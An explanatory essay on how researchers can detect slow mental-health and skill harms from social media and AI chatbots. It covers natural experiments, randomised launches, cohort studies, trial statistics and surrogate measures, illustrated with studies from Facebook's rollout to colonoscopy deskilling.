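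The main weakness is that Facebook didn't choose colleges at random. It started with elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Eckles points out that students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook arrived, by about as much as the estimated effect. The result therefore depends on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed in parallel at places like Harvard and at community colleges. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 and its 95% range includes zero. Dropping the last group also makes the result statistically insignificant.

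Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had the longest exposure and perhaps the most vulnerable students, so leaving it out should lower the estimate. Eckles answered that if those students were already at higher risk, there is more reason to doubt that their mental health would have moved in parallel with everyone else's.

Another of the researchers' analyses avoids this dispute by comparing students at the same college at the same time. Those who had started earlier had been exposed to Facebook for longer, and they seemed worse off. This comparison is valid only if older and newer students would otherwise have differed in the same way at every college. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that early Facebook slightly worsened students' mental health. They are much weaker evidence about later social media, because Facebook had no news feed when it launched.

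The study appeared in a journal in November 2022, almost 19 years after the Harvard launch and 14 years after the last survey it used.

### Broadband in Italian towns

Broadband internet came to Italy in 1999. It had reached only 117 of about 8,100 municipalities by the end of 2000, and about half by the end of 2005. In *Lost in the Net?*, Donati, Durante and colleagues (2022) compared this expansion with hospital records from 2001 to 2013 for everyone born between 1974 and 1995 who left an Italian hospital with a mental health diagnosis. These records are less open to bias than people's own reports of how they feel.

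The researchers used each town's distance from the nearest major telephone exchange rather than simply comparing early towns with late ones, because richer or more urban towns may have got broadband first. Towns near an exchange tended to get broadband sooner because phone companies had to lay optical fibre from the exchange to the town. Engineers had chosen the exchange sites long before the internet. Distance served as what economists call an instrument, a factor that changes people's exposure but should not affect their health in any other way. The researchers could allow for lasting differences between near and distant towns, so they only had to assume that distance did not begin to affect mental health for some other reason just as broadband arrived.

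The study found no clear effect across all ages, but a large one among people born between 1985 and 1995, who were 6 to 16 years old in 2001. Going from no coverage to full coverage raised by 37 percentage points the probability that a town had at least one young man in hospital with depression or anxiety in a given year. For eating disorders in young women, the increase was 26 points. People born between 1974 and 1984 showed no comparable rise.

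Those figures describe a town's chance of having at least one case, not an individual young person's risk. According to a Columbia Business School summary, young people's risk of a mental health admission rose by more than 20% in fully connected towns. Self-harm and compulsory admissions also rose, which greater awareness of mental illness is unlikely to explain.

Without the instrument, the estimated increase falls from 37 points to 0.2. Donati and colleagues suggest that confounding hid the effect in the simpler analysis, and that broadband may have had a larger effect in towns where distance from an exchange determined when it arrived. Both explanations are possible, but such a large gap is a reason to treat the result with caution. One check supports the result. Among towns that still had no broadband in 2005, those closer to an exchange had seen no clear change in young people's hospital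 cases.

The first version of the broadband study came out in March 2022, about 23 years after broadband reached Italy, and a journal published it in 2025. The time harms take to appear explains only part of the delay, since the hospital records ended in 2013. In both the Facebook and broadband studies, researchers reused data that others had collected for different purposes. If researchers had planned the comparisons in advance, they could have had answers years earlier.

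### Italy's four-week ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. The block was sudden, was unrelated to anyone's health and did not affect neighbouring countries. Economists studied it using GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because the site publicly records their work with exact times.

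Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it (*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, 2024). Less experienced Italian programmers became more productive. On the first two working days after the ban, they were about 10% more likely to record any output.

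Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended, and estimated that losing ChatGPT cut output by 6.4%. In their data, less experienced programmers had gained the most from access. They argue that four days is too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. The two teams also used different comparison countries and measures of output, but the difference in follow-up length may well explain their opposite results.

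The ban was also incomplete. Programmers could still use other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

A four-week ban is far too short to reveal a slow harm. If a year of ChatGPT use caused 100 extra cases of some illness in Italy, spread evenly over the year, the ban would prevent about eight.

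Skill loss would be hard to see even with a longer ban. A programmer might finish 100 tasks a month before ChatGPT existed, 110 with its help and 97 after losing it. Ten of the 13 lost tasks would reflect lost help, and three would reflect lost skill. Someone who saw only the fall from 110 to 97 could not separate the two. Bonabi and colleagues' data begin about two months after ChatGPT's release, so they don't include the earlier level. The researchers also found that programmers' use of new languages fell by 8.4% when they lost access. That suggests ChatGPT had encouraged people to try new languages, but it doesn't show how well they could write them unaided.

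### Why distress at withdrawal is a poor measure of harm

Companies have often withdrawn companion chatbots or some of their features, and these events are more relevant to mental health than programmers' output is. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. That October, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat.

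In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 such disruptions and analysed 19. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from related Reddit forums, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after, and used software to label each post and comment for signs of distress. They then used a statistical model to compare the period after each disruption with the forum's earlier trend, adjusting for changes in three unrelated forums.

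In an average disruption, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5%, compared with 10.1% for anxiety and 5.8% for stress. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before, about 2.2% would contain it afterwards. The estimate for suicidal language is quite uncertain, with a 95% range from a fall of 1% to a rise of 25%. The rise was larger when users lost something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or romantic conversation.

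These figures describe forum posts, not illness. Upset users may post more than contented ones, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if few people felt worse. Do and colleagues also included most kinds of disruption only if users had visibly objected, which made them more likely to find distress.

Even a perfect measure of users' distress when the companion was withdrawn would not show whether using it had harmed them. The invented loneliness scores below illustrate why.

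| | Companion that helps | Companion that harms |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 10 | 10 |
| During use | 8 | 12 |
| Two weeks after removal | 11 | 15 |
| A year after removal | 10 | 10 |

Loneliness rises by 3 points in both columns, so a study that stops after two weeks can't distinguish a helpful companion from a harmful one. After a year, people who lost the helpful companion are lonelier than they were while using it, and people who lost the harmful one are less lonely. Even this longer comparison would miss permanent harm. If the score in the second column were 12 after a year, removing the companion would seem to have made no difference.

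Character.AI's age limit could support a better comparison, because 17-year-olds lost open-ended chat while 18-year-olds kept it. Researchers could compare the health records of users just below and just above the limit. But the two groups would differ in access for a year at most, and some teenagers would lie about their age.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied the start of use rather than its end. They matched 1,984 Replika users with Reddit users who had similar posting habits and language but discussed ordinary chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. They compared the groups' posts over two years. For Replika users, this period was centred on their first post in a Replika forum. Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking increased more among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups.

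The study covers a year after that first post, which is long enough to catch some slow harms. But people chose when to start using a companion. In interviews for the same study, many described first trying one during a lonely period, and one had chosen a celebrity character who resembled a girlfriend who had died. A bereavement or break-up could lead someone both to start using the app and to write sadder posts. Difference-in-differences controls for stable differences between people, but not for a crisis that occurs just as use begins.

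Using each person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting point may also distort the result. By definition, the year before contains no posts from those forums. If the year after includes them, lonely language would increase even if nobody felt any different, because people discuss loneliness openly there.

The two studies link more suicidal language both to starting to use a companion and to losing one. Using a companion could be harmful and losing it could be painful, but people may also write more about their distress whenever something important changes in their lives.

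### How little one or two years can settle

School phone bans in the United States offer a test of withdrawal in which lawmakers decide who is affected. Florida restricted phones in schools in 2023, and many other states followed. In *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, Saffer (2026) used a yearly national survey of parents about their children. The paper's May 2026 version covered more than 167,000 interviews about children aged 11 to 17, from 2016 to 2024. Only Florida had two years of data after its ban, while Indiana and Louisiana had one each.

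Saffer compared these three states with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the bans, and found no clear evidence that the bans reduced screen time or improved well-being.

To find out how large an effect the method could detect, Saffer left out the three states, picked three others at random and added an artificial effect to their data. He repeated this 1,000 times and adjusted the effect until the method found it 80% of the time. For every real outcome, the 95% range included both zero and this smallest detectable effect. The results therefore don't show that the bans failed. The bans could have done nothing, or had an effect just big enough for the study to have a good chance of finding it.

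Only three states had changed their policy, which limits how much the 167,000 interviews can show about cause and effect. Anything else that changed children's lives in Florida in 2023 could be mistaken for an effect of the ban.

A later version by Saffer adds data from 2025, when 21 states enforced bans. It still finds no evidence of better mental health and describes the results as preliminary. The additional states make the estimate more precise, but most of these bans were only months old, so the data reveal little about slow effects.

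Longer follow-up can change the findings. In the earlier version, Saffer cites a Florida study in which test scores improved in the second year of the phone ban, and a ten-year Norwegian study in which girls' mental health improved after schools banned phones. But as more American states adopt bans, fewer states without them remain for comparison. A report of "no effect" after a chatbot's first year would deserve similar caution.

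### A launch designed to give an answer

A company could design its launch so that researchers don't have to rely on luck, most importantly by randomizing the order in which groups get the product. If Facebook had ordered colleges at random, elite universities and community colleges would have been spread across the early and late groups. Apart from Facebook's effect, outcomes in those groups would then have followed parallel trends on average.

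The company could randomise either accounts or whole regions.

| | Random accounts | Random regions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Potentially millions | Perhaps dozens |
| Spillovers between people | Can blur the comparison | Mostly stay within a region |
| Health data needed | Links to individual records | Regional totals and launch dates |
| Best suited to | A new feature, such as long-term memory | A whole new product |

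Some people would also have to get the product later, after a delay longer than the expected latency.

The delayed group could still be a small share of users. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people a year normally enters hospital with a mental illness, and that a new feature raises this to 1.5 in 1,000. A study would need about 78,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of those offered the feature never used it, the difference would halve, and each group would need about 280,000 people. The two groups together would be less than 0.1% of a billion users.

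Researchers should publicly name their main outcomes before the launch. If they tested 20 unrelated outcomes on a harmless product at the usual 5% significance threshold, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Braghieri and colleagues reduced this problem by combining all the survey's questions about recent mental health into one index. A company might choose psychiatric admissions as its main outcome for adults and school attendance or test scores for children.

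Researchers can link exposure to health or school records without revealing people's identities to themselves or the company. In the Facebook study, the organisation that ran the student survey added the semester of Facebook's arrival to each response, then removed anything that could identify the college. If users consented, a health service could likewise match a list of accounts and start dates to its records, then remove identifying details. If only one in ten users agreed, the company would have to invite about ten people for each participant needed. If the company launched the product region by region in a random order, researchers would need only each region's launch date and hospital totals.

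### Objections to a random order

Yuan and colleagues argue that assigning people to use or avoid a companion chatbot would be impractical and unethical, because people adopt these products for personal reasons. This objection is strongest against trials that tell people to use a chatbot. A random launch order only determines when people may choose to use it. If the company plans to release the product to everyone anyway, the delay exposes nobody to additional risk and temporarily protects some people if the product turns out to be harmful.

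The delay could also deprive people of something useful, such as a companion that eases loneliness, but before the launch nobody knows whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Delaying a new feature should cause less distress than taking away one that people already rely on. The company should tell users about the study and appoint independent reviewers who can stop the launch if serious harm appears or end the delay early if the feature proves clearly beneficial.

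Companies will also worry that launching in a random order would lose them users to rivals. According to Eckles, Facebook gave priority to colleges where it heard that a competitor might appear, which a random order would have prevented. But a company could delay a feature for only a small random group and release it to everyone else immediately. Companies also have practical reasons to launch in stages. Facebook did so partly because its servers could not handle everyone at once. Some companies already experiment with access. The companion app Chai, for example, tested limiting users' visible chat history to the most recent 14 days.

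People in the delayed group might use another company's chatbot. If half of them found an equally harmful substitute, the measured difference would be about half the true effect. Researchers could ask people in both groups what else they used, and recruit more people so that they could still detect the smaller difference. But if almost everyone in the delayed group used a rival chatbot, the study would show only whether this product was worse than its rivals.

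Companies can no longer randomise first access to general chatbots that a billion people already use, but they can still randomise who gets a new feature or when each account gets a new model. That would show whether the change adds to the harm, but not how much harm the rest of the chatbot already causes.

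## What do trials and surveys that follow users over time show?

Researchers outside the companies can survey the same people more than once, or pay volunteers to use a chatbot or give one up, though they can't decide who gets a product first. Two American studies of AI and depression, both led by the psychiatrist Roy Perlis, show how much results can depend on the method.

### A link in January, none in May

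*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, January 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people conducted in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least daily. Everyone also filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression, scored from 0 to 27.

After the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and similar characteristics, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% range 0.55 to 1.62). Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression, and those aged 45 to 64 had 54% higher odds. Personal use was linked to higher scores, but use for work or school was not.

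Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use* that the correlations were too small to worry about even if they were real. He also argued that depressed people tend to overestimate how much they use technology, which would create a false link between technology use and depression.

The second objection is stronger. If everyone misjudged their AI use to the same degree, the errors would usually weaken a link, but errors that grow with depression can create a link where none exists. The first objection is right that the average is small, since one point is about a sixth of a standard deviation. But an average of one point could mean one point for everybody, or ten points for one person in ten and none for the rest.

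Perlis and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they couldn't tell whether AI use or depression came first. Depression might lead people to use AI, or something else, such as isolation, might lead to both. The researchers wrote that their results fitted these explanations as well as they fitted harm from AI.

In May, much the same team published *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), which followed people using three waves of a survey conducted between June 2024 and January 2025. Of 19,099 people at the start, 15% used AI several times a week or more. At follow-up, the PHQ-9 scores of these frequent users had changed by 0.18 points less than other people's, with a 95% range from 0.94 less to 0.59 more. The study found no sign that AI use made depression worse.

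### Imitating a trial with survey data

The May study used target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol for a randomised trial they would like to run but can't, then use existing data to imitate that trial as closely as possible. *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* traces the framework to a 2016 proposal by the epidemiologists Hernán and Robins.

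| | Ideal trial | The May study |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Frequent AI use or little use | The same, by people's own account |
| Who decides | Chance | Each person, with statistical adjustment afterwards |
| Starting point | The day of assignment | The first survey |
| Outcome | Depression score at follow-up | The same, for those who returned |

Writing the protocol first prevents some common mistakes, such as starting follow-up at different times for different groups. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, 70% of which had at least one bias caused by their design.

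Measuring AI use before symptoms rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, because depression that begins in December can't have caused AI use in June. Researchers also have to make the groups alike at the start, because depression already present in June could have caused the AI use.

Suppose, with invented figures, that depressed people score 15, everyone else scores 5, and AI has no effect. If 40% of frequent users and 20% of other people are depressed, the groups average 9 and 7, and a one-off survey shows a two-point difference that looks like an effect of AI. Researchers can correct this by counting each depressed frequent user as half a person and each other frequent user as one and a third. Both groups are then 20% depressed and average 7, so the false effect disappears.

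The correction only works for things the researchers measured. Suppose losing a job makes people use AI more and also makes them depressed later. If the survey didn't ask about jobs, the groups will still differ after the correction.

The May study has other weaknesses. Only 3,109 people (16%) returned for follow-up, so the result would look too reassuring if frequent users who became severely depressed were especially likely to drop out. The study also covered less than seven months.

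Another problem is that the frequent users were already using AI when the study began. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* lists comparing existing users with non-users as one of the design flaws that can mislead. If AI had raised someone's score from 5 to 8 in the spring of 2024 and the score then stayed at 8, a study that began in June would find no change.

The two studies don't quite contradict each other, because January's result was mainly about daily use and May's was about use several times a week. The May data were also older, although the study came out later. Still, the upper end of May's range, 0.59, is below both of January's main estimates. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*, the researchers suggested that confounding may explain the earlier findings. That seems the most likely explanation of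 the findings on average depression over a few months. Neither study tested for delusions, which the PHQ-9 doesn't cover.

How often people use AI may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no link between frequency of use and depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer. Again, the students' moods may have influenced what they used AI for.

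### What MIT and OpenAI randomised

A trial can rule out confounding only for the factors that researchers assign at random. The month-long study of 981 people by MIT and OpenAI is often cited as evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, but it can't show this because it didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They divided participants into nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of chatbot and three kinds of conversation.

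| Feature | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | The researchers, at random |
| Personal, non-personal or open-ended topics | The researchers, at random |
| Time spent per day | The participants |
| Whether to use a chatbot at all | Nobody, since every group used one |

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for things that happened during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

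To test the effect of time spent, researchers would have to assign it, for example by limiting some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour. The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use, because participants averaged about five minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged under 28.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month, but without a comparison group that used no chatbot, we can't tell whether ChatGPT was responsible. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish in which loneliness fell over the semester even in the group without the app. It fell faster in the group with the app, and only that extra fall can count as an effect of the app.

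Even randomised comparisons need care when they adjust for usage time. At equal usage times, people who used either voice version were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal usage therefore leaves out any effect the voice had by keeping them talking, and can reintroduce confounding.

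*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion report, states that the researchers first measured emotional dependence at the end of week one, so any dependence that had already formed became part of the starting level. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 61% did not complete the study.

### Two weeks without AI

Another way to randomise exposure is to take AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to lose access to more than thirty AI assistants for either one day or two weeks.

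Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also reported meeting more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the effect, if real, doesn't depend on treating it as a companion. The researchers found no significant change in emotional state or wellbeing more broadly.

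This is better evidence of cause than the MIT result, though the effect is small. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended, but by then only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group were still answering. Volunteers also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

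Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the time they spent on it each day made no difference. That would fit a harm that builds up slowly. But sign-up dates weren't randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways.

Other trials have lasted longer than two weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial that randomised 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no AI. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a six-month trial, but of AI exercise partners rather than general chatbots.

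### A mental health app in Mexico

The best six-month evidence on mental health comes from a very different product. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. Half, chosen at random, got free access to Mindsurf, an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy that includes an AI chatbot, a mood diary and guided exercises. The others waited six months for access.

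Over the six months, access improved an index of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. In the follow-up surveys, 50% of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without. Severe depression and severe anxiety also became less common, and the researchers found no evidence of harm. At six months, 82% of participants still answered the survey, which strengthens the result.

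The Mindsurf trial doesn't show that ChatGPT or a companion app is safe. Mindsurf's maker restricts the chatbot to mental health topics, has professionals review some conversations, and uses a second AI system to look for signs of acute distress. The women in the trial were already distressed, so they had more room to improve than most people who use a chatbot for work.

Women in the treatment group also used the app very little, averaging 242 minutes over the six months. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour a day passes that total on the fifth day. By the last week, only about 10% of the women were still using the app, so dependence had little chance to develop.

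*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports a feasibility trial in which depression scores fell by 2.7 points with a therapy app and by 2.5 points with ordinary ChatGPT. A general chatbot may therefore help some users feel better, but the trial doesn't show what months of open-ended use would do.

### How rare a harm can a trial rule out?

Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them becomes psychotic. That doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the true risk is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases among *n* people is

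(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that could still plausibly produce no cases. For small risks, the answer is close to

p = 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a trial with 1,000 participants and no cases excludes only risks above about 3 in 1,000. A risk just below that limit would mean almost 3 million cases among a billion users.

| People exposed, with no cases | Risks the trial can exclude | Chance of seeing at least one case if the risk is 1 in 10,000 |
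|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Above 1 in 333 | 10% |
| 2,000 | Above 1 in 667 | 18% |
| 10,000 | Above 1 in 3,333 | 63% |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users would therefore not occur at all in nine out of ten trials with 1,000 participants, even though it would affect 100,000 people among a billion users. Only participants who used the product count towards *n*, and in the Mexican trial fewer than half of the 1,964 did.

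The rule also assumes that the researchers would have found every case. If 1,500 people drop out of a trial and nobody finds out why, the absence of cases among those who finish is much weaker evidence. The trial must also last longer than the harm's latency. A four-week trial of 30,000 people could miss even a very common harm if it takes a year to appear.

All of this applies to a condition that hardly ever occurs without the product. If 1 in 1,000 people would have developed it anyway, an extra 1 in 10,000 would raise the number of cases from 10 to 11 in every 10,000 people. A trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. For harms this rare, case reports, clinics and telemetry are more likely to give the first warning.

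### When the average hides a minority

Even a large study can miss harm to a minority of users if researchers look only at averages. Suppose frequent AI use raised depression scores by 10 points in 5% of users, which could turn mild symptoms into severe ones, and lowered them by 0.7 points in everyone else. The average would fall by about 0.17 points, almost exactly what the May study found.

Perlis and colleagues used causal forests, a machine-learning method, to search the characteristics in their data for groups that AI affected differently. They found no significant differences. But if frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, the follow-up included only about 470 of them, and a vulnerable 1% would be about five people. The method also can't find a group defined by something nobody measured, such as a family history of psychosis.

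The researchers said they could not rule out large effects in a very small group. After the January survey, Perlis told NBC News that AI use probably goes with worse moods in some people and with no change or better moods in others, according to Experience Life.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial that randomised 2,028 adults to versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions had no detectable effect on average emotional health compared with the cold ones, and the 95% range was only 0.05 standard deviations either way.

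The researchers then tracked how much each person liked the chatbot and how sad they felt when conversations ended. In 23% of participants, sadness grew while liking faded, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a warm version of the chatbot rather than a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, there was one additional case for every 11.

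The 23% by itself is weak evidence, because scores fluctuate by chance and some people would show the pattern anyway. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence, although it was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test for an increase. The pattern is also a warning sign rather than an injury, but average wellbeing scores alone would not have shown it.

Good average results can hide harm too. In the Mexican trial, severe depression fell by about 27 cases per 1,000 women. The app may have prevented 27 cases and caused none, or prevented 37 and caused 10. The trial can't show which, because nobody can observe the same woman both with and without the app.

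Researchers can partly address this by choosing vulnerable groups in advance, such as people with earlier psychosis, and recruiting enough of them to analyse separately. Excluding these people may be safer for them, but the trial can't show whether the product is safe for people like them. Trials should also report how many people in each group got much worse. With 1,000 people per group, a difference between 6% and 4% would only just be statistically significant.

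### What children's cohorts could add

Effects on child development may take ten years to appear, and no trial will keep children on or off chatbots for that long. Cohort studies, which follow the same children for years, are a more realistic source of evidence. They already collect much of the data researchers would need, including school results, friendships, sleep and mental health, often starting before the child first used AI.

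Researchers lack a good record of exposure. A sixteen-year-old in 2036 won't be able to say accurately how often she talked to a chatbot at six, or which one. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed American adolescents and young adults about how often they turned to AI for such advice and how helpful they found it. Similar questions would be far more useful in a cohort study, because researchers could link each child's answers to that child's health before and afterwards.

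A few questions a year would be enough to start, covering which products the child uses, for how long, and whether for homework, entertainment or company. If the family consents, researchers could use the app's usage records, which would be more accurate than memory. Researchers running cohort studies should start asking soon, while some children still use little AI and can serve as a comparison.

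The age of a cohort also limits which effects researchers can study. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study has followed nearly 12,000 American children since they were nine or ten, but they were already teenagers when ChatGPT came out. Its years of earlier measurements could serve as a baseline for studying how chatbots affect older teenagers. To study effects on learning to read or making first friends, researchers need children who are starting school now.

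A cohort of 10,000 children, 1,000 of whom used companion chatbots heavily, could detect an average difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation in outcomes such as reading or loneliness, but not a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 children. Confounding would also remain a problem, since lonely children may seek out chatbots, but researchers could at least check whether the loneliness came first.

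## Can a short-term measurement stand in for harm years away?

Cohort studies of children will take years to produce results, but researchers may get an earlier answer from a surrogate, a short-term measurement used in place of a long-term outcome. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke, because a drug that lowers it within weeks will usually prevent some strokes years later.

### When a surrogate works

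In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once we know the surrogate's value, also knowing whether someone was exposed must not help us predict the final outcome. In the invented figures below, short sleep is the surrogate for depression two years later.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot, condition holds | Chatbot, condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who sleep too little | 20% | 40% | 40% |
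| Later depression among short sleepers | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Later depression among everyone else | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Later depression overall | 5.2% | 6.4% | 8.4% |

In the middle column, the chatbot causes depression in people only by reducing their sleep, so people who sleep too little have the same risk whether or not they use it. In the last column, it also harms people in another way, perhaps by drawing them away from friends. Researchers who measured only sleep would then predict a 1.2 percentage point rise in depression, but the real rise is 3.2 points.

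A surrogate can also exaggerate a harm. If stress causes both poor sleep and depression, people who sleep less will have more depression even if lost sleep doesn't cause it. A chatbot that keeps people up late would then look more dangerous than it is. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), hidden confounding of this kind leads to overestimates and can even make a product's short-term and long-term effects point in opposite directions.

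### How heart drugs passed the wrong test

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned heart attack survivors to a placebo or one of two drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. It included only people whose extra beats had already responded to a drug in a preliminary phase, so the treatment was working by the short-term measure. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated.

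The extra beats were probably a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms. Prentice's condition failed because a patient with a steady heartbeat on the drug was in more danger than the heartbeat suggested.

Loneliness scores could mislead researchers studying companion chatbots in a similar way. Before chatbots, people with low loneliness scores usually had friends. A chatbot might lower someone's score while she sees less of her friends, and a researcher who relied on the score would expect her to be better off in five years. CAST is a reason to be especially careful about declaring a product safe because a surrogate has improved.

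### The surrogate index

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several short-term measures into a surrogate index. Using more measures leaves fewer ways for a product to cause harm without affecting any of them.

1. The school has old records of students' unaided test scores after three months, their weekly hours of practice, and their exam results two years later. Researchers use them to find a formula: predicted exam result = 20 + 0.6 × test score + 2 × hours of practice.
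2. They randomly give half of a new group an AI tool. After three months, students with the tool average 55 on the unaided test and practise for 4 hours a week. The others average 60 and practise for 5 hours.
3. They put the new figures into the old formula. It predicts an exam result of 61 with the tool and 66 without it, so the estimated harm is 5 points.

In symbols, the estimate is

effect = E[μ(S, X) | tool] − E[μ(S, X) | no tool]

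where S stands for the short-term measures, X for things known about each student beforehand, μ for the formula from the old records, and E for an average over the students in the trial.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The first is that the two groups in the trial differ only in the treatment, which random assignment ensures. The second is that Prentice's condition holds for all the short-term measures together. The third, comparability, is that the same short-term results lead to the same long-term outcome in the old data and the new.

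A new kind of product makes the last two assumptions less plausible. In the old records, students who practiced for five hours spent all that time working things out themselves. If they now use an AI tool for half of that thinking, five hours may lead to a worse exam result, but the formula will still predict the old one. The tool might also damage something the school never measured, such as the habit of checking an answer. Researchers could discover either problem by waiting two years for the exam results, but the index is meant to avoid that wait.

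The method has worked well for companies predicting their own sales. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers based only on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing policy, so the index added something that short-term revenue alone lacked.

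The surrogate index performed less well in a larger check. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with direct results from randomised tests at Netflix. The two matched about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant, but most tests found no clear effect, which makes a match easier. If Netflix had used the index to decide which changes to launch, the direct results would have supported 79% of the launches (precision), but Netflix would have missed about a third of the changes that those results supported (65% recall). The "long-term" results were measured after only two months, on a product whose users Netflix already knew well. A forecast of psychiatric illness two years after the launch of a new companion app would probably be much less accurate.

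### Did AI make Polish doctors worse at colonoscopy?

Skill loss is the easiest slow harm to measure early, because researchers can take the tool away and test people without it. They then have to predict only whether an early loss will last. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers how companies run such forecasts, calls an early effect an "autosurrogate" when it stands in for the later effect on the same measure.

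The best-known evidence of skill loss in working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and after that it was switched on only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

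The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

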